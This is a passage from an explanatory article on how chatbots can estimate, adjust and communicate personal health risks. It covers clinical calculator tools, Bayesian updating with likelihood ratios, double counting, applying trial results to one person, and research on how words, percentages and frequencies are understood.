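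The same reasoning applies to an ordinary chatbot. Asking it the same question 100 times and averaging the answers would give a steadier number, but the average would keep any error the answers share.

### Letting the model run a calculator

The heart-disease results suggest that the language model should read the person's description and a calculator should produce the number. *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators* (Kumar, Seifi and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that works this way. The chatbot connects GPT-4o to eleven widely used medical calculators and asks for missing values before running one. When requests came in full sentences, 86.4% of its responses were correct, compared with 61.6% for GPT-4o alone. Wrong results fell from 16.8% of requests to none.

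When requests used medical shorthand, such as "pt" for patient, 2.4% still produced a wrong result. The calculator's arithmetic was correct in these cases, but the model had entered the wrong values. In 2% of the full-sentence requests, the chatbot assumed a required value without asking for it. That mistake is hard for a patient to notice, because the answer still comes from a respected calculator.

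*RiskAgent* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) worked on a larger scale, with 387 calculators from the medical website MDCalc. The system retrieves likely calculators for a question, picks one, fills in the values, runs it and reviews the result. On questions with a numerical answer, it picked the right calculator 98% of the time but entered the values correctly only 71% of the time. It chose the right final answer 76% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o alone and 59% for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The final score can exceed 71% because the questions were multiple choice, and a slightly wrong entry can still lead to the right option.

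These scores measure agreement with the calculators, not with patients' outcomes. The team also generated the questions from the calculators, so every question had a suitable calculator. *RiskAgent* therefore shows that a small model can use these tools fairly well when a suitable one exists.

More recent work uses messier material. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* describes a system that extracts data from real hospital documents, which can include discharge letters several pages long, and leaves the calculation to fixed code. In *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, the model can run QRisk3, a British calculator for heart disease and stroke risk, then change one value and run it again. A patient who smokes could use this to see the figure for a non-smoker. But that figure is the risk for non-smokers whose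 other entries match the patient's, and the patient's own risk after quitting may be different.

The calculator's code also needs checking. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) found more than 20 errors in a popular test's own versions of 55 medical calculators. Some versions had wrong coefficients, and others had typing errors that silently set part of a score to zero. Some of these errors affected the answers that the test counted as correct. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) reports that models often failed this test even when they identified which calculator to use, but a few of the answers marked wrong may have been correct.

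### Choosing the wrong calculator

Patients rarely name the calculator they need, and *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) notes that doctors typically describe a goal without specifying a tool. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 118 tasks of this kind. The models had to search a hospital database, decide which calculators to use and run them. Even the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, had trouble identifying all the calculators that a vague request called for. Many models also did the calculations themselves instead of using the software provided.

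One request can require several calculators in sequence. Someone who arrives at hospital with chest pain might need one score for whether they are stable, another for the risk of a heart problem and a third for the risk of dying. If that person asks "How bad is it?", each calculator could return a correct number for a different question.

A calculator that predicts the right outcome may still not apply to the person. SCORE2, for example, isn't meant for people who already have heart disease or diabetes, among others. In the test by Ferreira Santos and colleagues, most models rarely used it for such patients, though Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 15% of cases. The opposite mistake, refusing to use SCORE2 for patients it does cover, was more common, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it for 55% of them. GPT-5 declined to classify four cases in which the notes didn't mention smoking, which seems sensible,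 since a real user could have supplied that information.

The best protection is to show the person which calculator the chatbot used, what outcome and period it predicts, and which values the chatbot entered. Kumar and colleagues' chatbot also marks the calculator's output with asterisks to separate it from the model's own words. If no calculator covers the person, a published rate for a stated group is usually the next best source. If neither exists, the model's own estimate can help, but the chatbot should say that the estimate is its own and compare it with the nearest published rate. If the woman with lung cancer gets an estimate far above or below the rate for her stage, the chatbot should be able to name the facts about her that explain the difference.

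## Adjusting the figure for personal details

A chatbot may find a sound base rate that leaves out something important about the person asking. Suppose the published rate is 10%, and a man then mentions a symptom it doesn't account for. If no risk calculator includes the symptom, the chatbot has to adjust the 10% itself. Bayes' rule gives the right adjustment, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds.

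### Updating with likelihood ratios

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. A finding's likelihood ratio is its frequency among people who have the outcome, divided by its frequency among people who don't. Bayes' rule then says:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the man's symptom occurs in 60% of people with the outcome and 20% of people without it, the ratio is 3. This triples his odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 people like him, 100 have the outcome, and 60 of those have the symptom. Another 180 people have the symptom among the 900 without the outcome. So 60 of the 240 people with the symptom, or 25%, have the outcome.

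The absence of a symptom also matters. Of the 760 people without it, 40 have the outcome, or about 5%. A chatbot that raises its estimate for every bad sign but never lowers it when a sign is absent will give figures that are too high on average.

A strong finding can still leave a low probability if the base rate is low. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast screening in a group where 1% of the women have cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8. That raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7%. When asked for this probability, doctors sometimes give the test's 80% detection rate instead.

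### Counting the same fact twice

Suppose the man mentions another finding with a ratio of 3. Multiplying again takes him from 25% to 50%, but this is right only if the two findings are independent given the outcome. That means people with one finding must be just as likely as the rest to have the other, both among people who have the outcome and among people who don't. Personal details often fail this test. Someone with a large waist usually weighs a lot too, so the second detail repeats much of the information in the first.

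The table uses the same 1,000 invented people. Each finding on its own has a ratio of 3 in every row.

| Relationship between the findings | Have the outcome and both findings | Have both findings but not the outcome | Chance given both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 50% |
| Partly overlapping | 48 of 100 | 96 of 900 | 33% |
| Almost the same fact | 54 of 100 | 162 of 900 | 25% |

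In the last row, the second finding adds nothing. Findings can also be more informative together than either ratio suggests. With these frequencies, the chance for someone who has both findings could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, which is Venn's problem again. To narrow that range, the chatbot needs data on how informative the second finding is among people who already have the first, or a prediction model fitted to both at once.

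The base rate may also already account for a detail. If 10% is the rate for smokers, raising it because the man smokes counts his smoking twice. Double counting is easy to miss when the base rate covers everyone. In the earlier heart-attack example, the risk was 6% for non-smokers, 14% for smokers and 7.6% overall, so smokers had 2.3 times the risk of non-smokers. Multiplying 7.6% by 2.3 gives over 17% instead of the correct 14%, because the 7.6% already includes smokers' heart attacks.

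Double counting can also happen during a conversation, when the user adds a detail after the chatbot has given an estimate. The chatbot can update that estimate using only the new detail, or start again from the base rate and use every detail. If it updates its last estimate using every detail, it counts the earlier ones twice.

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how much an earlier estimate affects the next one. They asked the small open model Qwen3-8B for the risk that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. When they changed the supplied earlier estimate from 10% to 90% and left the patient's current condition the same, the new estimate rose by 26 percentage points. When the prompt included the model's own earlier estimate, the model's error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. Repeating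 evidence left 97% of estimates unchanged.

Seven other models of up to 32 billion parameters also did worse, on average, when they saw their earlier estimates. But Qwen3-8B did poorly even without seeing its earlier estimates. Its Brier score, a measure of squared error, was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Earlier estimates may affect larger models less. Still, it seems safer for a chatbot to recalculate from the base rate whenever the user adds something important.

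### Whether models use the base rate

People tend to neglect base rates. In one experiment, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed volunteers short personality descriptions, supposedly of people from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told some volunteers that the group had 70 engineers and others that it had 30. As *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) shows, the odds that a given description belongs to an engineer should be 5.44 times as high with 70 engineers as with 30. If a description fits engineers four times as well as lawyers, the probability that it belongs to an engineer should be 90% with 70 engineers and 63% with 30. The volunteers judged mostly by how well the description fitted the stereotype and largely ignored how many engineers were in the group.

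Early results for language models were mixed. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found in 2024 that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people, according to *CogBias* (2026). In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models ten questions about beliefs, including some of this kind. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while a smaller version answered five and an older version two. GPT-4 also gave mostly rational answers.

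Recent models rarely make mistakes in adjusting a base rate when the problem states the numbers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models 20 scenarios with a stated base rate and test accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3-8B were all almost exactly right. But in a small pilot with problems written as stories, Qwen3-8B was off by 30 points on average and GPT-4o mini by 11. Each average comes from only four problems, and both models are small. Still, someone asking about their own health writes a story and almost never supplies a likelihood ratio, so the near-perfect scores came from an easier task.

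A model that has to estimate the likelihood ratio itself can make the base rate irrelevant. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, before and after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. Their answers were close to what Bayes' rule implied from their own estimates. But in at least 99% of trials, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the probability that the person who performed surgery is the doctor should be 100% whatever the base rate.

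The order of the questions also changed Claude's answer, though it shouldn't affect a person's odds. Claude gave 100% as its final answer all 210 times when it first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, but its median answer was 95% when that question came last.

### How much weight models give each detail

*Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each personal detail changes a model's estimate. The researchers created 20,000 imaginary patients with 20 risk factors and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for each patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, ten times per patient. They then fitted a surrogate to the answers, a simple formula that stands in for the model and adds or subtracts a fixed number of percentage points for each detail. The formula explained between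 68% and 88% of the variation in the answers.

| Detail | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years older | +7.8 | +6.3 | +6.2 |
| Diabetes | +14.6 | +8.3 | +4.9 |
| Chronic kidney disease | +12.4 | +5.0 | +5.3 |
| Smokes now | +5.4 | +6.1 | +2.6 |
| Family history | +2.9 | +2.5 | +3.2 |
| Waist-hip ratio higher by 0.1 | +0.04 | +0.39 | −0.03 |
| Uric acid higher by 1 mg/dL | +0.04 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

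Han and colleagues highlight the waist-hip ratio, which counts 9.3 times as much in Claude's estimates as in GPT-4's, and uric acid, which has the wrong sign in Gemini's. Neither would noticeably change anyone's figure. The disagreement about diabetes is much more serious, because diabetes adds almost ten points more to GPT-4's estimates than to Gemini's, and US guidelines recommend a statin once total risk reaches 7.5%.

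The formulas also did well on real people, ranking 357,113 UK Biobank participants by risk slightly better than two standard risk scores did. But 6.4% of the participants had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, while GPT-4's formula predicted an average of 13.7%, Claude's 11.8% and Gemini's 7.9%. The standard scores also overestimated the risk, at 7.9% and 14.2%. A model can weight personal details sensibly relative to one another and still start from a figure that is far too high.

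Some of the weights the models gave to personal details came from outdated medicine. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from age, sex and a blood marker called creatinine. A 2009 formula also raised the result by 15.9% for Black patients, an adjustment that medical experts have since rejected. With the other details equal, estimates for Black patients were higher than for White patients by 15.3% from GPT-4, 22.7% from Claude and 0.8% from Gemini. An estimate that is too high can hide kidney disease and delay treatment. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have dropped the adjustment, but a user can't tell from a single answer whether they have.

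Details unrelated to the outcome can also change an estimate. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four models to score 50 invented patients for their risk of psychiatric hospitalization, then added as many as 50 facts such as eye color and pet preference. Some responses gave these facts a weight and a medical-sounding reason. One added 0.5 for having a driving licence, as a "potential barrier to accessing care", and another subtracted 0.1 for drinking coffee.

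Panda and colleagues' tests don't support their conclusion that irrelevant facts destabilised all four models, because Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant effect under three of the four prompts. They report that the first five facts caused the largest shift, but part of that shift probably comes from their measure, which is the size of the change from the original score in either direction. It starts at zero, and ordinary variation between runs would raise it even if the facts had no effect. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o mini, whose scores kept drifting as facts were added. The prompts told the models to leave out baseline risk, so the scores weren't probabilities.

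Models can also give too little weight to relevant details that arrive late. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), models judged the urgency of emergency cases at five points in each patient's conversation with a nurse. What patients said after describing their main complaint didn't improve the judgments.

### A risk factor's weight is not the effect of changing it

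Even a correct weight for a personal detail doesn't show what would happen if someone changed that detail. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with PREDICT, a calculator based on more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, it gives a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If she changes the medication entry to "no", the figure falls to 11%.

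She would be badly wrong to stop taking her tablets because of this. Doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk of heart disease and isn't one of PREDICT's inputs. The 11% is the risk for women who never needed the tablets. If trials showed that the tablets cut risk by a quarter, her risk without them would be about 20%, because three-quarters of 20% is 15%.

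Among patients who already have a heart condition, obese people sometimes have lower death rates than thinner ones. One likely reason is that many of the thinner patients developed the condition because of something more dangerous, such as their genes, so gaining weight wouldn't help them. Early in the pandemic, a model of covid deaths in the UK gave smokers a lower risk than similar non-smokers. The model also included lung disease, which smoking causes, so it counted some of the harm from smoking as harm from lung disease. Its makers warned against reading the result as cause and effect, but France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policies.

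A model can also mislead doctors when it leaves out treatment. Researchers once built a model to find pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home, and it predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had given them intensive care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12% of asthma patients would die at home but 4% die with intensive care, and that 8% of other patients die. A model trained on these records would correctly predict 4% for asthma patients. If a doctor sent them home because they seemed to be the safest group, their risk would triple from 4% to 12%.

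The child-welfare example had the same problem, because the rate of repeat calls depended on how many cases the county investigated. Van Geloven and colleagues want model makers to estimate a separate risk for each option, which they call "prediction under interventions". A chatbot should apply the same standard. If someone asks whether to stop a drug, it shouldn't run a calculator with and without the drug and present the difference as the drug's effect.

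### Applying a trial's result to one person

Randomised trials avoid much of this trouble because they assign treatment by chance, so the treated and untreated groups start out alike on average. The usual way to apply a trial's result to one person is to estimate their risk without treatment, then reduce it by the relative effect from the trial. If a drug lowers risk by 25%, for example, this means multiplying the person's untreated risk by 0.75.

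| Risk without the drug | Risk with it | Benefit | People treated to prevent one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 5 points | 20 |
| 4% | 3% | 1 point | 100 |

The same relative effect gives the person at 20% five times the absolute benefit it gives the person at 4%. Researchers call this risk magnification. This difference matters most when the drug also does harm. If the drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of people at either risk level, it would be more likely to cause a bleed in the person at 4% than to prevent the event.

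The method assumes that a treatment's relative effect is the same at every level of risk, which is clearly wrong for some treatments. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* gives the example of trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug that blocks a protein called HER2. The drug works mainly in patients whose tumours make a lot of that protein, so a high risk of relapse isn't enough to make it useful.

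The choice between a risk ratio and an odds ratio also matters for people at high risk. A fall in risk from 20% to 15% cuts the risk by 25% and the odds by 29%. For someone whose risk is 60%, a 25% cut in risk gives 45%, while a 29% cut in odds gives about 51%. A trial in which most patients had a risk near 20% can't easily show which estimate is right.

In 2020 an expert panel published the PATH Statement, which recommends ways to estimate how a treatment's effect varies between patients. Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020) note in *Using Group Data for Individual Patients* that medicine has traditionally used everyone in a trial as the reference class, partly because comparisons of one subgroup at a time are unreliable. When a treatment works overall, the panel recommends combining many of a patient's features into a predicted risk, then comparing the treatment's effect at different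 levels of that risk.

*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 analyses that took this approach. In 23, researchers reported that the effect varied. Of those, 13 found differences only in the absolute benefit, as expected if the relative effect is constant. In the other ten, the relative effect seemed to vary too, though in no consistent direction. It was larger for high-risk patients in five, but the benefit was limited to patients at medium risk in three and to those at lowest risk in two. A constant relative effect therefore looks like a reasonable starting assumption, which a chatbot should state openly and drop when there is good evidence against it.

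Some researchers try to predict each patient's treatment effect directly from features such as age or a gene. These analyses typically tested 17 features, and with that many, a pattern can easily appear by chance. Selby and colleagues rated 32% of the claims from these analyses as credible, compared with 87% of those based on predicted risk. Their criteria favoured the simpler, risk-based approach, but only 10 of the 41 analyses that predicted effects directly had checked their predictions on outside data.

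A drug that prevents one event for every 20 people treated doesn't necessarily help one of them and do nothing for the other 19. If 100 people take it and their average risk falls from 20% to 15%, the drug may have prevented the event in five people and left the rest unaffected, lowered everyone's risk by five points, or prevented the event in eight people and caused it in three. The trial's averages are the same in each case.

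The statistician Stephen Senn has long criticised claims about "responders" on similar grounds. Suppose a migraine drug stops 70% of every patient's attacks. If a trial treats one attack per patient, about 70% of patients will look like responders and 30% like non-responders, although the drug works equally well for everyone. To distinguish this drug from one that always works for 70% of patients and never for the rest, researchers have to treat the same patients repeatedly, with and without the drug. They can't do that when the outcome is death, so a chatbot has no basis for telling someone that they will be one of the people a heart drug saves.

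The starting risk also has to be the risk without treatment, which many calculators don't provide. Some of the patients whose data were used to build QRISK3, the British heart-risk calculator, began taking statins during the study, and van Geloven and colleagues point out that its makers didn't adjust for this. If someone's untreated risk is 8% but the calculator gives 7% because similar patients took statins, subtracting a quarter for the effect of statins gives 5.25% instead of 6%. This counts the statins' benefit twice, once in the calculator's figure and again in the adjustment.

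## Stating the number so that it is understood

People can misread even a well-chosen and carefully adjusted figure. European drug leaflets call a side effect "rare" if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, but most readers imagine a much larger risk.

### Words or numbers

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public interprets words such as "rare" and "common", and whether people prefer numbers. Average readings of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% in different groups, and individual answers from 0 to 80%. Even the lowest average was 70 times the official maximum of 0.1%. "Common" officially means 1% to 10%, but average readings ranged from 34% to 71%, and individual answers from 10% to 100%. Some people therefore took "rare" to mean a higher risk than others took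 "common" to mean.

*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) found the same tendency in ten randomised trials, where people thought side effects were more likely when the risk was described in words rather than numbers. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence that the official European terms make probabilities seem higher than they are, but the direction of the effect varied for other terms. In one study, words made low probabilities seem higher and high probabilities seem lower.

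Tailoring a risk estimate to the person may make it easier to misjudge when it is given only in words. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* describes an experiment in which people estimated tailored risks less accurately than generic ones when they saw only words, but not when they saw words and numbers together. A chatbot that considers someone's whole history and then answers "fairly unlikely" could therefore mislead them more than a general leaflet would.

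Words also convey more than a probability. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) explains that "possible" draws attention to an event happening and "not certain" to it not happening, though both can describe the same chance. Doctors may also soften bad news by saying that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise the understatement, but those who take it literally will be too hopeful.

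Adding a number fixes much of this. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), an experiment with 1,202 people, found that people's interpretations matched the intended meaning better when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. In 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words. Ancker and colleagues rate the overall evidence on preferences as weak, so a chatbot should include a number by default but give a plain description if someone asks for one.

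### How chatbots interpret the same words

In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four chatbots to interpret ten terms, such as "rare" and "possible", in questions a patient might ask. They sent each chatbot 800 questions between 10 and 13 March 2025, varying how serious the condition was and how anxious the patient sounded.

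The chatbots often gave no number. This happened in 31% of replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 76% from Grok 2.0, 93% from Gemini 2.0 and 94% from ChatGPT-4o. The rate was higher for anxiously worded questions, at 43% for Claude and 91% for Grok, even though anxious wording made the replies 69% longer. The chatbots were also less likely to give a number when the condition was serious.

A chatbot could explain that "rare" has an official meaning on European drug leaflets, give that range and offer to look up the drug. Some caution is fair, because a particular doctor may have meant something else by the word.

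In a second experiment, the researchers required a single percentage. The table shows average answers for mild conditions and calm wording.

| Term | Official European meaning | Average public reading | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 10.6% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |
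| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' readings were closer to the public's than to the official scale. This fits most of the table, but for "common", Grok and Claude were nearer to the official limit of 10% than to the public average. Claude also treated "common" as hardly more likely than "uncommon".

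These errors could easily frighten someone. Gemini might have said that about two-thirds of patients get a side effect listed as "common" on a European leaflet, where the word means at most one in ten. The numbers also changed with the tone of the question or the seriousness of the condition in 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and term, although neither affects the official definition. All four models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be better at finding and using the official scale.

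### Choosing a word for a known probability

A chatbot may also have to do the reverse and put a calculator's output into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) tested nine language models on this task. Each prompt listed 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood or a patient having cancer. The model had to choose one of seven terms for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

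The researchers measured consistency by repeating each prompt ten times and checking how often the model chose the same word. Their calibration score doesn't compare forecasts with outcomes, as calibration usually does. It measures whether a model uses stronger words for higher numbers:

1. Take every pair of cases that the model described with different words.
2. Score the pair 1 if the stronger word went with the higher number, 0 if it went with the lower number, and a half if the numbers were equal.
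3. Average the scores, then lower the result if the model never used some of the words. The main version multiplies it by log(number of words used) / log(7).

For example, a model that calls a 25% chance "unlikely" and a 75% chance "likely" scores 1 for that pair. If it used only three of the seven words throughout the test, its final score could be at most 0.56, even if it never put two cases in the wrong order.

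| Model | Calibration, likelihood | Calibration, uncertainty | Consistency, likelihood | Consistency, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.18–0.70 | 0.07–0.28 | 0.45–0.96 | 0.45–0.89 |

The title's phrase "consistent but miscalibrated" mostly describes the small models. A small version of DeepSeek R1 scored 0.96 for consistency on likelihood but only 0.18 for calibration, so it reliably repeated poor choices. GPT-5.4 was almost perfect on likelihood. Its words also matched an experts' scale to within 8 percentage points on average, while seven of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. A patient could still misunderstand GPT-5.4. Teigen notes that researchers rarely test such scales on the public and often find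 large gaps when they do.

Every model scored badly on uncertainty, but the scores probably understate how well they did. Even the least certain cases in the test weren't very uncertain. If the most likely value was 55%, about 95% of the listed estimates would fall between 41% and 68% in the least certain case, and between 52% and 58% in the most certain one. A sensible model wouldn't call either case "completely uncertain", yet it would lose marks for never using the phrase. When the researchers scored the models against the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

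That is still far below its score for likelihood. Giving the models exact summary figures instead of 100 estimates didn't help either, so the difficulty seems to be choosing the words. There may be no good choice, since readers don't agree on how wide a range "somewhat certain" implies. A chatbot can avoid the problem by giving the range in numbers.

### Choosing a form for the number

A 4% chance can also be written as "4 in 100" or "1 in 25", or shown as a picture with 4 of 100 people coloured in. Ancker and colleagues compared formats like these as part of Making Numbers Meaningful, a large review of research on communicating health numbers. For this part they used 466 findings from 161 articles, where a finding is one comparison of formats on one outcome. The table gives some of their ratings of the evidence on how large a chance seems.

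| Choice | Effect on how large the chance seems | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "1 in 25" or "4 in 100" | "1 in 25" seems larger | Strong |
| "4%" or "4 in 100" | No difference | Strong |
| Picture of all 100 people, or the number alone | The picture makes it seem smaller | Strong |
| Picture of only the 4 people affected, or the number alone | The picture makes it seem larger | Strong |
| "90% succeed" or "10% fail" | Success seems likelier in the first wording | Strong |
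| "10% fall ill" or "90% stay well" | Illness seems likelier in the first wording | Moderate |
| Words and numbers together, or just one of them | Results conflict | Insufficient |

Some of these ratings look generous. For example, five of the twelve findings that compared a full picture with a number showed no difference. The ratings also don't show which format people understand correctly, because a format that makes a chance seem smaller can also bring people's impression of it closer to the truth. On that question, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the evidence about finding, remembering, comparing and calculating with single probabilities was weak or insufficient.

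Studies disagree on whether people find or remember numbers better as percentages or as frequencies such as "4 in 100". Two favoured percentages, one slightly favoured frequencies, and another found no difference. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024) nevertheless recommends frequencies out of 100 and advises against percentages. The better argument for frequencies is that "4 out of 100 people" makes clear that the number counts people. That would have helped the patients who thought a Prozac side effect would spoil a third of their sexual encounters. A percentage works just as well if the sentence names the people and the period.

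**Denominators.** Besides seeming larger, "1 in 25" is harder to compare with other risks. Someone comparing it with "1 in 50" has to remember that the bigger number means the smaller risk, whereas "4 in 100" and "2 in 100" are easy to compare. The review found moderate to strong evidence that people calculate better when rates share a denominator, but mixed evidence on whether the size of the denominator changes how large a risk seems. For risks below 1%, "2 in 1,000" is probably easier to picture than "0.2 in 100", as long as every figure in the answer is out of 1,000.

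**Decimals.** In one large study, people remembered whole-number percentages best and remembered percentages less well with each added decimal place, up to three. In another, extra decimal places made the chance seem larger. A chatbot that calculates a 7.6% risk of a heart attack should usually write "about 8 in 100", which also avoids claiming more precision than the estimate has.

A surgeon might tell a patient with a broken collarbone that an operation cuts the risk of the bone failing to heal by 79%. *Communicating study results to our patients* uses this example and adds that the operation prevents one such failure for every nine people treated. The two figures imply that the bone fails to heal in about 14 of 100 people without the operation and 3 of 100 with it. The patient needs these absolute risks because the 79%, a relative reduction, doesn't show how large the benefit is.

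Someone who asks for their odds wants to understand them, so absolute figures should come first. In *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) note that relative differences have more effect on how effective an action seems and on what people intend to do, whereas people calculate more accurately from absolute probabilities. They therefore think that no format is best for every purpose. The persuasiveness of relative figures is a good reason to be wary of them. After a randomised trial about statins, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) similarly suggested, in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, that frequencies are the most suitable way to present a treatment's effects.

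A chatbot should state both the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't, such as "of 100 people, 4 have a heart attack and 96 don't", because neither wording is neutral. In all eleven findings on good outcomes, success seemed more likely when researchers stated the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. For bad outcomes, four of eight findings showed a similar effect and four showed none. Few professionals state both chances. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 decision aids, which are leaflets or websites that help patients choose between options, and found that only 10 gave both chances for the same outcome.

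A picture of 100 people should include those who avoid the outcome, since showing only those affected can make the risk seem larger. People remember the numbers better if the picture uses human figures instead of blocks. But adding a picture of all 100 people to "4 in 100" doesn't change how large the risk seems, so a chatbot that can only write text isn't at much of a disadvantage. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* gives no reason to prefer such graphics to still pictures.

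Stories need more care than pictures. In three of four findings, anecdotes about people who suffered a side effect made the side effect seem more likely. A chatbot that adds a patient's story from a web forum could cancel the benefit of presenting the number well.

No format prevents every misreading, so it helps to check what the person understood. *Communicating Numeric Risk Information to Patients* (Ellen Peters and two colleagues, 2025) advises doctors to use "teach-back", asking patients to explain the information in their own words. A chatbot could do the same when the decision is important, and correct any mistakes in the explanation.

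### What "people like you" leaves out

"Out of 100 people like you, 8 have a serious complication" is better than "your risk is 8%", because it makes clear that the number comes from a group. But "like you" doesn't specify which features the group shares with the reader.

Using the invented register, a chatbot could tell the man awaiting an operation that 8 out of 100 people like him have a complication, which is the rate for all the patients, or that 20 out of 100 do, which is the rate for his closest matches. The second version would suggest that someone had counted at least 100 similar patients, when there were only 25.

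Readers may assume that the figure accounts for whatever they consider important about themselves. If the man has diabetes, he may think the 8% takes it into account, though it covers every patient in the register. The opposite mistake is just as easy. A non-smoker who hears that 6 out of 100 "people like you" will have a heart attack may lower the figure because she doesn't smoke, even if the 6% already describes non-smokers.

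The chatbot would be clearer if it told the man that, among all patients who have this operation, whatever their age or health, about 8 out of 100 get a serious complication within 30 days. It could then add that 5 of the 25 patients closest to him in age, weight and other illnesses had one. If a calculator used twenty details, listing them all would make the answer hard to find, but the chatbot could name the few that affected the figure most and offer to list the rest. It should also mention any important detail that the figure leaves out.

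The period is even easier to forget than the group. Of the 198 decision aids, 143 named the group that the numbers described, but only 68 gave the period.

### A bad answer rewritten

Suppose a man asks whether he should take the invented drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack from 4% to 3% and causes serious bleeding in 2% of people, with both figures covering ten years. A chatbot replies:

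> A heart attack is unlikely for people like you, at around 1 in 25. This drug cuts the risk by 25%. Serious bleeding is uncommon (1 in 50).

The numbers are correct, but the answer makes the choice hard to understand. On average, the public takes both "unlikely" and "uncommon" to mean about 18%, which is more than four times the risk of a heart attack and almost nine times the risk of bleeding. The 25% sounds like a large benefit, but the drug prevents a heart attack in only 1 of 100 people. To weigh that benefit against the risk of bleeding, the man would have to work out a quarter of 1 in 25 and compare the result with 1 in 50. He also doesn't know what period the figures cover or what "like you" means.

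A better answer, assuming the figures come from men of his age who don't smoke, would be:

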